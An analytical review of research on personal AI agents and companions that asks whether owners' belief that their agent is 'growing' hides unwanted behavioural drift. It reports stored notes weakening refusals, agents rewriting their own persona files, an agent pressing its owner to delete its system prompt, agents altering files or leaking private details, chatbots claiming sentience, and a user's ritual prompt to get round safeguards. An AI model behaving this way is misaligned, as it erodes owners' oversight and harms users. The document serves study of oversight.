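# How Stories of AI Growth Affect What Users Notice

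## How a personal AI agent changes, and what its owner can see

A personal AI agent is a language model with memory, tools and the ability to act over many steps, sometimes without a prompt from its owner. A companion is an AI system that a person uses mainly for an ongoing social or romantic relationship, and companions increasingly use the same technology as agents. Either may behave differently after some weeks than it did on the first day. Many owners explain the difference as growth, saying that the agent has matured or that its real self has begun to show. This explanation may lead people to accept changes they would otherwise have flagged. No known experiment has varied the explanation and then measured what people notice, so the evidence has to come from related research.

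The question is most pressing for lay operators, people without professional training in AI who set up, run or sustain an agent or companion. Suppose that Marta, a retired teacher, installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Setup begins with "hatching", which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as a sequence of prepared questions about the agent's name, its style of reply and how it should address its owner. Marta names her agent Otto, and the name is saved in a text file. Another file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's persona, tone and behavioral boundaries, according to the file list in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). SOUL.md is a persona file, a text file that defines an agent's identity and that the agent may be allowed to edit. Other files hold long-term memories and daily notes. A timer called the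 "heartbeat" runs the model about every thirty minutes, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, so that Otto can check Marta's email or write to her first.

Real owners resemble Marta more than one might expect. For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions and lived with them for three months to two years. Six had no programming experience when they started.

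The model inside such a system keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. At every turn, the program gives it the persona, memories, recent conversation and new message, and the model computes a reply from that text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where the reply y depends on the model's parameters θ, the new task x, and the stored notes M(x) that the program retrieves for that task. Otto can therefore change because the vendor has altered θ, or because the text given to the model has changed while θ has stayed the same.

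### Four sources of change

Vendors sometimes replace a model and keep its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier deepseek-chat through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. The example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of disclosure at nine model providers. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but the notes cover launches and prices far better than changes in how an existing model behaves. Seven providers also run a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version of the model its chatbot was using.

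Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they queried 189 model services and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words of its answer. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something has changed in the model or in the software or hardware that runs it. They found about three dozen likely shifts. The method does not distinguish a retrained model from new chips, and ordinary customers have no practical way to run even this check.

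In conversation, Marta would notice only that something seemed wrong with the agent. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, similarly complained in March and April 2026 that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them a new model. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and finally added an instruction to keep answers short. It announced the lower reasoning default inside the product, but its engineers took more than a week to find the bug. At first, they struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback.

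OpenClaw records the provider, the model version and the "thinking level" in a file, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the program. If someone had switched Otto to another model, Marta could find the new name there. But if the file lists a name like deepseek-chat, that name stays the same when the vendor changes the model behind it, and nothing on her computer would show the change.

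An agent's memory changes its replies even when the vendor does nothing. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each, and then asked five models for personal advice with and without what the chatbot had learned. A stored user profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice. The increase was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In *PersistBench* (2026), removing memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though a failure rate of roughly 30% remained.

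Stored experience can also produce a loosened constraint, a limit that the agent keeps less often than before or not at all. Zhao and colleagues let agents complete harmless web tasks and save notes on how they had done them, then gave the agents harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of these requests without notes and 50% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. All seven models in the study got worse on all three safety benchmarks, although their parameters had not changed. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with equally long extra instructions, GPT-4o's rate fell back to 38%, so longer prompts were not the cause. They attribute the effect to the notes recording how to finish a task but never when to refuse one. These are older models, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

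Marta would notice Otto agreeing with her more, referring to things she had mentioned in passing and getting through errands with less fuss. She would learn about a weakened refusal only if she, or someone else with access to Otto, asked for something it should refuse. In the memory files, she could see the stored notes and whether each came from her or from the model, which she couldn't tell from conversation. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and found that some companion programs save the model's impressions of the user alongside what the user said. A reply that sounds familiar could be based on either. OpenClaw has an optional background job, "dreaming", that consolidates recent memories into a lasting file without notifying the owner.

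An agent may also rewrite its own persona file. Everything in an OpenClaw workspace is plain text, and in Bau Lab's account the agent can read, edit and extend any of it. If Otto edits SOUL.md on Tuesday night, the change is part of the description it starts from on Wednesday. The companion program pulse, which Feng and colleagues examined, prompts the model to revise any record of itself, the user or their relationship that has not changed for 30 days, and after 90 days the prompt puts more stress on growth. Marta might notice a new tone, a new opinion or nothing unusual. To see what had changed, she would need to compare the current file with an older copy, which a lay operator has little reason to keep. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the experimenters denied every OpenClaw agent permission to write to its own SOUL.md, hoping to prevent the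 personality drift that Scott Shambaugh had documented earlier that year in an agent called MJ Rathbun.

Finally, Marta can change the instructions herself. She knows what she typed, but she may not know everything it did. SOUL.md keeps tone and behavioral boundaries in one document, so a person who trims it to make the agent less stiff can also remove a limit. Professionals misjudge such edits too. Anthropic tested its instruction about short answers for several weeks and saw no harm until a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. It is also not always clear whose idea an edit was. One of Feng's interviewees deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, "at his strong suggestion", where "his" refers to the agent. A file history would attribute that change to her, and only the chat log would show that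 the agent had asked for it.

### Measuring drift in long conversations

An agent drifts when its behavior gradually moves away from how it behaved at the start, without its operator deciding to change it. To measure drift, researchers need a baseline, which is the earlier behavior they compare against, and a scale for rating each later reply.

In *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program and its partners, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each word, to measure how close it is to its standard assistant character. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over many replies for each character and for the model answering as its ordinary assistant self. The "assistant axis" is v = (average activation as assistant) − (average activation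 across characters). For any new reply with average activation h, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is a single number, high when the model is close to the standard assistant and low when it is closer to a bard or a ghost.

Another AI system then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or prose, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in the step from one reply to the next. This suggests that the movement was not building up inside the model. In a separate test, a series of practical questions brought a model back from a criminal persona to its usual range.

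Moving away from the assistant persona was associated with worse behavior. Lu and colleagues used a first turn to move Qwen 3 32B to different points on the axis, then asked it harmful questions. It tended to comply more often the farther it had moved, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one staged conversation, the same model told a user whose relatives were worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The users were simulated and none of the three models was at the frontier, which limits how far these results apply to today's commercial products.

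Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to real use in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long coding sessions from 29 volunteers. At chosen points they copied a session, asked the copy an unrelated question ("What's your favorite programming language?") and then discarded the copy so that the question didn't affect the original. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the cautious assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the average score after the real session. On one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models showed a gap of at least 0.30. A model that had disclaimed any preference in a fresh chat would, after the real session, name Python and defend the choice.

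Ding and colleagues also found that, across the whole collection, the shift was already there a tenth of the way into a session and shrank slightly after that. Text from somebody else's session produced a comparable shift, so the effect did not depend on the agent's own history with its user. Both results complicate the everyday picture of an agent that changes slowly with experience. The absolute size of the shift is uncertain, because judges from five model families disagreed even about whether the average gap was positive or negative. The ranking of models was steadier. When the researchers added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

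Other studies find different timing and a different direction. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 160 of 449 sessions with voice assistants for older adults' care. In sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. Over a third of all drift episodes were "boundary drift", which, judging by its name, is the type closest to a loosened constraint. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that three models told to be cold grew warmer over 100 turns, while those told to be sarcastic became somewhat less so. Both changes moved the models back towards their default manner. If Marta had asked for a brusque Otto, she would have seen him soften over a long evening and might well have taken it for affection.

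### Growth stories

A growth story explains an agent's change as development, and it comes in two forms. In a maturation story, the agent is learning, gaining experience or growing up. Marta might say, "He's been with me since spring, and he's learned when to stop asking permission." In a self-discovery story, the agent is waking up, or its real self is emerging from under its restrictions. An owner might say, "That isn't a fault, that's Otto finally talking as himself."

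Both stories are understandable, because Otto does accumulate information about Marta and use it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that users see real adaptation but wrongly infer a lasting inner change from it. Months of conversation change a person constitutively, through changes in the nervous system, but they change a companion only configuratively, in files that someone can edit, swap or delete while the underlying model stays the same. The distinction fits memory and persona files well. It fits a vendor's update less well, since an update can change the model itself, though for reasons unrelated to the relationship.

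Users can know what triggers an agent's behavior and still believe a story about its growth. One woman Feng and colleagues interviewed had set the timer that activated her agent. When the agent then looked up a school she had once regretted not attending, she was moved. She accepted that the timer was her own doing but maintained that the agent had chosen for itself how to spend the time.

### From seeing a change to acting on it

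Such an agent is meant to change in some ways. Bau Lab's agents installed their own email software, repaired a broken browser and wrote down what they had done so that the repair would survive a restart. An owner who welcomes such changes, or who prefers the warmer Otto, has made no error. The worry is limited to changes the same owner would have objected to if shown the old and new behavior side by side, without a story about growth.

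Even then, Marta's response involves four separate steps. She has to notice the change and judge it a problem. She may then tell the vendor, an online forum or a friend, and she may act on it, for instance by restoring an old file or switching Otto off.

Some people get further through these steps than others. One participant in the study by Feng and colleagues noticed that her agent no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself as it used to. This bothered her, and she suspected a change on the vendor's side. She tried several repairs, then stopped using the system for a time without finding the cause. Another participant discovered that her agent had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she cut its access to read-only. This is an enforced limit because program code carries it out. Asking the agent to be more careful would have set an advisory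 limit, which holds only while the model follows it. Reporting a problem also helps, because what one owner notices may be part of a pattern. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made its diagnosis possible.

The steps also matter for interpreting research. A count of complaints covers only the people who told someone, so it can't distinguish an owner who saw the change and liked it from one who missed it. A growth story could lead to either result. Marta might never compare Otto with how he was in the spring, or she might notice the difference and put it down to progress.

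## The case that stories of growth hide changes

On one view, an owner who believes that her AI agent is growing will notice fewer unwanted changes in it than she would if she thought of it as software. The argument for this view has three parts, none of which depends on the owner being gullible.

People expect a growing thing to change, so they stop judging it by how it used to behave. When a ten-year-old crosses the road without asking, her parents don't wonder why she has stopped behaving as she did at six. Suppose that in April Marta's AI assistant, Otto, asked her before sending an email in her name, and that by August it sends the email and tells her afterwards. If Marta thinks of Otto as a program, she may want to know what broke, but if she thinks it has grown up a little, she has no reason to compare it with how it behaved in April.

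Marta may still wonder why Otto stopped asking. She can tell herself "He knows me better now," but that would fit almost any cause. The vendor may have changed the model, the stored notes may describe many finished errands and no refusals, Otto may have rewritten a line in SOUL.md, or Marta may have deleted the line herself. Each cause needs a different fix, and she would have to check files and release notes to tell them apart, but she doesn't look because she already has an explanation. A self-discovery story also keeps her from looking into behavior that is odd rather than convenient. If Otto begins to contradict her or write about its own wishes, she can assume the real Otto is emerging.

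In this argument, a story of growth also affects what Marta thinks she owes Otto. Something that grows comes to seem like a person, and people give each other privacy and a say in decisions. Reading Otto's notes begins to feel like reading a friend's diary, and restoring an old persona file feels like undoing part of a person. Marta therefore looks less often in the places where a change would show, and she puts fewer restrictions on Otto.

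If this is right, the story interferes with all four steps from seeing a change to acting on it. Marta has no baseline for noticing changes, and she judges any change she does notice to be progress. She may tell a friend about it, but as good news, and she leaves Otto's permissions as they are. These effects don't all depend on one another. An owner who remembers April well may still accept an easy explanation, and one who suspects a fault may still feel that she shouldn't read the diary.

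### Growth as a reason for trust

Some users want their companions to change. One participant in *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of companions with a visible virtual body, expected to feel closer to a companion that could "adapt and also grow older". Another would accept the death of a companion modeled on a fictional character. Others disliked the idea, and one feared that an AI that aged might "reduce what I love about the AI before". These remarks are about appearance, and several describe imagined changes. Still, users who dread change have a reason to remember the old version, so the memory of it probably fades for only some users.

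The reason growth would make an agent seem like someone is less obvious. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists the ability to learn, grow and change one's beliefs among the features that would incline people to grant an AI moral status. Animals slowly become distinct individuals through their own experiences, while people are used to software that follows fixed rules. This account of how people think is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

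There is better evidence that people attribute behavior to an agent's own mind when its makers wrote that behavior into it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, without telling them at first that Day had a goal for each conversation. One participant concluded, "It has a mind of its own." In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's instructions, which made some participants feel more in control and others disenchanted. But nobody could have read those instructions earlier, so the study can't show that belief in a mind stopped anyone from looking for them.

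Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, come closest to stating the whole view in print, although they write about organizations that deploy agents, not about companions. They accept that a model learns during training, because training changes its parameters. In their view, people go wrong when they move from that sense of "learns" to saying that a deployed agent learns from its conversations. Only stored text accumulates from those conversations, and like Fabes and colleagues, they deny that it amounts to development.

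The slide matters because it changes what people infer from a good record. If Otto has answered the pharmacy correctly two hundred times, Marta has reason to expect the next such answer to be correct, as she would with any reliable software. With a human assistant, she could also infer something about character, and might then let the assistant handle her banking. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an agent's record supports only the narrower conclusion, and that talk of maturity tempts people to draw the wider one and expand permissions accordingly. They would limit each permission to the conditions in which the agent has already performed well. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues strengthen this advice by showing that stored notes can weaken an agent's refusals, so an agent can become less careful even as it gets better at its errands.

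Their main example is Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023 and that soon professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it capped their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think this wording made some remedies easier to see than others, such as software that monitors a session for unusual output. They describe their paper as conceptual rather than empirical and concede that they can't show different wording would have led to different decisions. Two of the three work at Redpanda, a software vendor. The example is also evidence against the stronger view, since Microsoft saw the behavior and restricted it even while describing the model as confused.

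Growth can also be an open argument for loosening limits. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", which begins with strong guidance and gradually transfers decisions to the developing AI, starting in limited domains. The proposal concerns how developers should raise future systems. An owner who deliberately followed such a plan would know which limits she had lifted and when. But if a limit weakened without her decision, she could mistake the change for the next stage of the plan.

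### Ten women and the agents they built

The most detailed evidence about owners like Marta comes from Feng and colleagues, who interviewed ten women and also compared the code of open-source agents. They found the women, aged 19 to 37, through public posts on one social media platform and talked with each for about an hour. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and three of those nine had several such relationships at once. The tenth called hers a friend and assistant. The researchers asked what each woman had built, what had moved or surprised her, how she thought the mechanism worked and what she did when something went wrong. Some participants demonstrated their systems.

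The participants understood what they had built but still experienced the agent as a separate entity with its own perspective. P1 (the paper identifies the women by number) had set up a monitor that passed observations about her to the model. She said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that "it feels more like a being with a soul". This suggests that a technical explanation wouldn't make users give up the story. Four of the cases concern how such a belief affects oversight.

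P3, who had programming experience, had been with her Claude-based partner for between one and two years. After talking it over with the agent, she deleted much of her system prompt at its "strong suggestion". The agent had complained that the prompt was too controlling, "as if I were writing an instruction manual for him". She had also seen how other users set up their companions and had discussed autonomy with the agent. Nothing in her account suggests that she had noticed a fault. She came to see the instructions as the problem, an idea that began with the agent they were meant to govern. The paper doesn't record which lines she removed or how the agent behaved afterwards, so the case shows that the agent gained a say over its own instructions, but not that a constraint loosened. P3 also kept the right to step in when tools or memory updates produced errors.

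The ability to notice changes suffers most in the case of P10, who had no programming experience. She went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals by itself. Forwarding the letters by hand would have been easier, but she wanted the agent to be able to "keep some things private from me". If she left the letters unread, she could not notice or judge a change in them. A pen pal might notice one but would have to find her to report it, and without a report she would have no reason to act. Feng and colleagues call this privacy an aspiration, because the interview didn't establish whether she later read any of the letters or what limits the tool placed on sending.

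P9 gave her agent similar freedom inside its own files. Once she saw it as a partner, she built it a place to record wishes it might never fulfill. It also wrote diaries and "handover letters", notes that one session leaves for the next. "I rarely interfere," she said. When the agent disclosed her occupation in a forum post, P9 noticed, told it this was a problem, and had it delete and revise the post. After that the agent generally consulted her, but the agreement was informal and advisory. P9 noticed an action with public consequences at once, but she might not have noticed a slow shift in the handover letters, even though a later session could start from them.

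P1 took the strongest action, cutting her agent's access to read-only after it had altered her files and broken its own messaging connection. She also spoke of a soul, so seeing an agent as someone doesn't rule out firm action. But she acted only after the damage, and a broken messaging connection is hard to overlook. The interview doesn't record whether she told anyone else.

All these accounts offer the least evidence about whether users tell anyone when they notice a problem. When the women did raise a problem, they mostly raised it with the agent. P6, for example, told her agent she was hurt that it had failed to remember her, then discussed design changes with it to prevent a repeat. This may repair the relationship, but it doesn't give vendors or other users the chance to recognize a pattern. The agent's reply also isn't independent evidence about the fault because, as Lasser-Chere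 and colleagues point out, the same process generates both the agent's behavior and its account of that behavior.

In response to these cases, Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility". Under this principle, owners need not read what an agent writes about itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and its actions in the outside world. This is consistent with the reasons P9 and P10 gave for not looking, and it would cover the forum post and the letters to pen pals. However, it does not fully protect against drift, because what an agent writes about itself can become part of the description it next starts from.

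*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar deference. It drew on 13 interviews and 43 survey responses from people with AI companions, and on 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. One interviewee encouraged her companion to define its own identity and hesitated to control its behavior. Another used custom instructions that the companion had written. Three said that the companion was the main organizer of the documents recording their history together. Such documents are the closest thing most owners have to a baseline, and in these cases the companion was organizing records that might reveal its own changes.

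### Drift in the user's own thinking

The discussion so far has treated the agent as changing and the owner's standards as fixed. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that users change too. They use "cognitive drift" for gradual changes in what a person believes, how confident she is and what she thinks needs checking, and "behavioral drift" for the matching changes in what she delegates, verifies and acts on.

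The proposed mechanism is a loop. A person's existing beliefs shape what she asks an AI system. She leaves some of the comparing and checking to the system and tends to trust the result, while the system adapts to her preferences and tends to agree with her. After many rounds, she considers fewer alternatives and feels more certain, even if she has learned nothing new. Each exchange seems reasonable, so she is unlikely to notice the overall change.

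This gives Marta another way to lose her baseline. She may remember correctly that Otto used to ask before sending an email but no longer think that asking matters. By August her standard has shifted along with Otto's behavior, so she accepts what she would have objected to in April, even though her memory is accurate. This can happen without a growth story, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues don't include such stories in their account. A story could still make the new standard easier to defend.

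Lopez-Lopez and colleagues make a theoretical argument, offering a framework, a set of conjectures and a research agenda but no new data. They add that drift is not harmful in itself, since repeated use can also help a person learn. They suggest a weekly review in which a user looks for questions she keeps rephrasing and for certainty that keeps rising, but say that researchers still need to test it.

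People who make this case rely partly on experiments to argue that users don't notice changes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people arrays of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, and participants working alone called 49.9% of the arrays sad. They then repeated the task with an AI system that leaned towards "sad", giving their own answer each time before seeing the system's. By the last block, they called 61% of the arrays sad. A comparison group that saw other people's answers showed no such shift.

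The evidence on awareness comes from another of their experiments, in which 120 people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and a biased one that consistently guessed too high. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates about as much as the biased one distorted them, but participants underestimated the biased one's influence, reporting that the accurate one had influenced them more.

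These experiments are sound, but they address a related question. They lasted for one task rather than months, and the biased algorithms were biased from the start, so there was no change in the system to detect. One result also runs against the idea that seeing an agent as someone makes people less wary. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI's answers on the faces came from another human, people gave way in 17% of disagreements instead of 33%, and they absorbed less of the bias.

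Chat logs show how far a user's thinking can move in extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. An AI system labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. One user asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the text into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot described the result as "emergent behavior". In this case, a user who knew about the safeguards used a story of self-discovery to try to get around them.

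Moore and colleagues chose these people because something had gone badly wrong, and they had no comparison group, so their figures can't be used to draw conclusions about ordinary users. Severe cases appear to be rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI, found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users in that study sent messages an AI had drafted and regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". They recognized the influence, but only after acting on it. Rating single conversations would miss a standard that slips a little each week, because no one conversation has to look alarming.

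### Firm limits and a missing comparison

Several of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed behaved in ways the argument does not predict. P6 let her agent order takeout but required it to ask her before paying. She expected a discussion before any change to its code or abilities, and she could review its routine activity afterwards. P10, who wanted the agent's letters to stay private, checked what permissions a tool needed before mentioning it to the agent. She did not want to give it a camera, even one that kept every image on her computer, because "I still want to look my best in front of my partner". Because she believed the agent was someone, she oversaw its letters less but also limited what it could observe, though she said a strong request might lead her to consider a camera pointed elsewhere.

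The women also did not explain away every fault. P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tools. She suspected the length of her prompt, the model and an overload of context, so she tried changing the prompt and removing tools. When nothing worked, she increasingly used a different model. P2 put her system aside because the agent no longer expressed itself in familiar ways. She was disappointed that the personality she had known was gone, though she could have called the change growth.

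Her reaction suggests that growth stories should not all be treated alike. A maturation story gives an owner a reason to let go of the past. In a self-discovery story, the agent has a true self, and once the owner thinks she has found it, she can compare later behavior with it. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed had saved her companion's description of what it was "in case I need to remind him". A survey respondent described a companion that went through several names until "he stabilized as his own self". Until the owner thinks she has found the true self, the story gives her a reason to accept changes, but it may make later changes easier for her to notice.

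Even a story about an agent maturing can make its owner more attentive if she sees herself as its teacher. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), an observational study of OpenClaw communities, describes people who become more aware of their own decisions as they gradually give their agents more autonomy. To teach an agent, they have to ask what it may decide alone, which Marta doesn't do when Otto stops asking about emails. Some of the supporting examples are users' own social media posts, and people who write about teaching their agents are probably more reflective than most users.

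The interviews are also weaker evidence about growth than they first appear. Feng and colleagues asked about autonomy, and their participants described an independent partner more often than a maturing one. The cases support the claim that people grant privacy and a say to an agent they regard as someone, but offer little evidence on whether a belief in growth removes the baseline or ends the search for a cause. The sample is ten women from one platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their agents, and nobody independently checked what they said about their systems. All ten had built or modified those systems, so they may inspect them more readily than the average lay operator. The researchers also looked for people in sustained relationships, which made them less likely to interview anyone who saw an early change, disliked it and left.

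Interviews also cannot reveal changes that owners never noticed. Finding those changes would require records of how each agent behaved in its first weeks and how it behaves now. Testing whether stories of growth hide them would also require a second group of owners, with similar agents and similar changes, who thought of their agents as software. Without that group, P10 could have left the letters unread out of respect for a growing partner or only out of ordinary reluctance to read someone else's mail.

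## The case that products and models supply the story

Owners may get the idea of a growing agent from companies and volunteer developers, who write it into their products, and from the model, which repeats it in conversation. On this account, the same design choices cause both Marta's belief that Otto is growing and her tolerance of its odd behavior. Talking her out of the belief would change little, because she would still have a program that presents its changes as progress and gives her few ways to check them.

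It is easy to show that products contain growth stories, because much of their text is public, but much harder to show that the products also make people tolerant.

### The story in OpenClaw's default files

OpenClaw gives every new agent a persona file that begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by calling the file "yours to evolve" and inviting the agent to update it as the agent learns who it is. The text combines a story of maturing with one of self-discovery. It addresses the agent rather than the owner, but OpenClaw includes it in the model's prompt, so it can influence how Otto talks about itself to Marta.

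A second file sets up the first conversation. OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* has the heading "Birth Sequence" and includes the line "You just woke up." Another OpenClaw version suggests the agent open with "Who am I? Who are you?" Once the workspace looks configured, OpenClaw deletes the script. If Marta later remembered Otto wondering who it was, the instruction that prompted the question would no longer be on her computer.

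Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, chose the wording deliberately. In a note with the revised templates, he explained that the new identity file "frames identity as discovery" (Steinberger, 2025, *BOOTSTRAP.md*). He wanted new agents to start with "spark, not corporate drone energy". His reason was stylistic, and nothing in the note suggests that he wanted owners to overlook faults.

Some of the default text should help owners notice changes. The SOUL.md template includes instructions to check before taking public actions that nobody requested, and adds, "If you change this file, tell the user". But these instructions are advisory, and the agent may rewrite the file that contains them. The stated reason for telling the user is that the file is the agent's "soul", so Marta could take news of a weakened boundary as news about Otto's inner life.

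OpenClaw also advises owners to keep operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md, and to use SOUL.md for voice, stance and style. An owner who did this could let the personality change without changing the rules. The default SOUL.md departs from this advice by including a rule against leaking private information.

Other people have extended the story. ClawDocs' unofficial *SOUL.md Guide* recommends a persona file that is "Aspirational, not constraining" and that evolves as the agent grows. Implexa's *EvoClaw*, a marketplace listing for an add-on, advertises a "Self-Evolving Identity Framework". Its instructions, also addressed to the agent, start with experience and reflection, followed by a proposed change, a governance step, an update to SOUL.md and a log entry. The add-on promotes a growth story, but if it works as described, its log of changes might also give an owner a better baseline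 than the default files do.

### Growth on a timer

Feng and colleagues compared the code of twelve open-source projects. Four present the agent as a companion, four present it as an assistant, and one, Letta Code, serves both purposes. The other three are components, such as a memory store, that plug into a larger system. For each project, the researchers recorded how it handles memory, identity, unprompted contact, background activity and actions in the outside world. Companions and assistants share most of their mechanisms, which suggests that the technology does not require the story of an agent with a life of its own.

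The most explicit growth story is in pulse, the companion program that prompts the model to revise unchanged records after 30 days and stresses growth more after 90. Only the passage of time triggers these prompts, whether or not anything has happened between the agent and its owner. Even if an owner likes her companion as it is, the program prompts for change after three stable months. Feng and colleagues caution that the prompts invite the model to rewrite its records and do not show that anything has grown.

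Pulse also generates events while its owner is away. A timer wakes the model and lets it choose to explore, create, contact the user or rest. Even if it chooses rest, the program saves an episode with a short note, which the model receives the next time it wakes. The agent can then tell its owner that it spent the afternoon resting. Sentient, an assistant, uses idle time to merge duplicate notes about the user and resolve contradictions between them, but it doesn't tell its owner about this. She may get different replies the next day without an explanation.

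This comparison supports the idea that design matters more than belief. Sentient's owner could miss a change even if she didn't believe in growth, because the program gives her so little to notice. But companions and assistants don't always differ this way. Leon, an assistant, keeps a first-person record of the service habits it has learned, and Feng and colleagues class OpenClaw itself as an assistant, despite its default persona.

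They also traced what happens when a user says no. In N.E.K.O, a companion, turning down a mini-game makes the program wait longer before the next invitation. GAIA, an assistant, has only a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. Miru, another companion, stores the user's responses to its messages in its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows the user this record. Users can't tell these mechanisms apart in conversation, so they may think the agent has learned their limits when it is only on a timer.

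Feng and colleagues chose the twelve systems for contrast, did not run any of them, and could not inspect commercial products. Their comparison shows what developers have built, but not whether users believed the story or missed anything as a result.

### Teaching Replika

Replika, a companion app from the company Luka, measures a companion's growth in points and levels. According to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?*, users earn points by chatting, and rising through the levels helps the companion "grow". Replika explains that the companion may try different topics or ways of interacting between levels 10 and 30, and is usually more consistent by level 50. It suggests that users change the subject if they dislike something the companion says. This guidance gives users a reason to treat an odd message as part of a phase, and changing the subject leaves no record of a problem.

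Replika presents its feedback buttons, including one labeled "Offensive", as the easiest way to "teach" the companion. A user who presses "Offensive" may therefore think they are teaching the companion rather than complaining to a company.

These help pages are undated, but parts of the story are several years old. By April 2024, Luka was promising in *Replika*'s App Store description that the companion "develops its own personality" as the user chats. The app has also rewarded users for reading a chat diary, according to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools. Users can also buy personality traits with gems, the app's currency, according to the same guide. Digi (2024), a rival companion app, similarly told users in its tips that votes on messages make companions' personalities "evolve to better suit yours".

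When Replika began making unwanted sexual advances, the idea that users were teaching it affected how at least one user responded. Vice's *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me* (2023) reported the case of L.C. Kent, who had downloaded the app in 2021. His Replika insisted that it could see he was naked and expressed anger that he had a boyfriend. Kent told it that he was uncomfortable. "I thought I was teaching it," he said, and he had not known he could give a direct command to stop. The Replika's replies then seemed intended to make him more uncomfortable, and he deleted the app.

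Kent noticed the behavior and judged it to be wrong. Because he believed he could teach the chatbot, he tried to correct it by explaining his feelings to it. Luka claimed at the time that Replika learned from users' responses, although the article doesn't establish that Kent got the idea from Luka. Another user told Vice that her Replika had started to act violently and that she had succeeded in training it to be kinder. Stories like hers make it hard for users to know when to stop trying to teach a chatbot.

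Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for such complaints on a larger scale. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they used software to pick out the 35,105 with a negative tone. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

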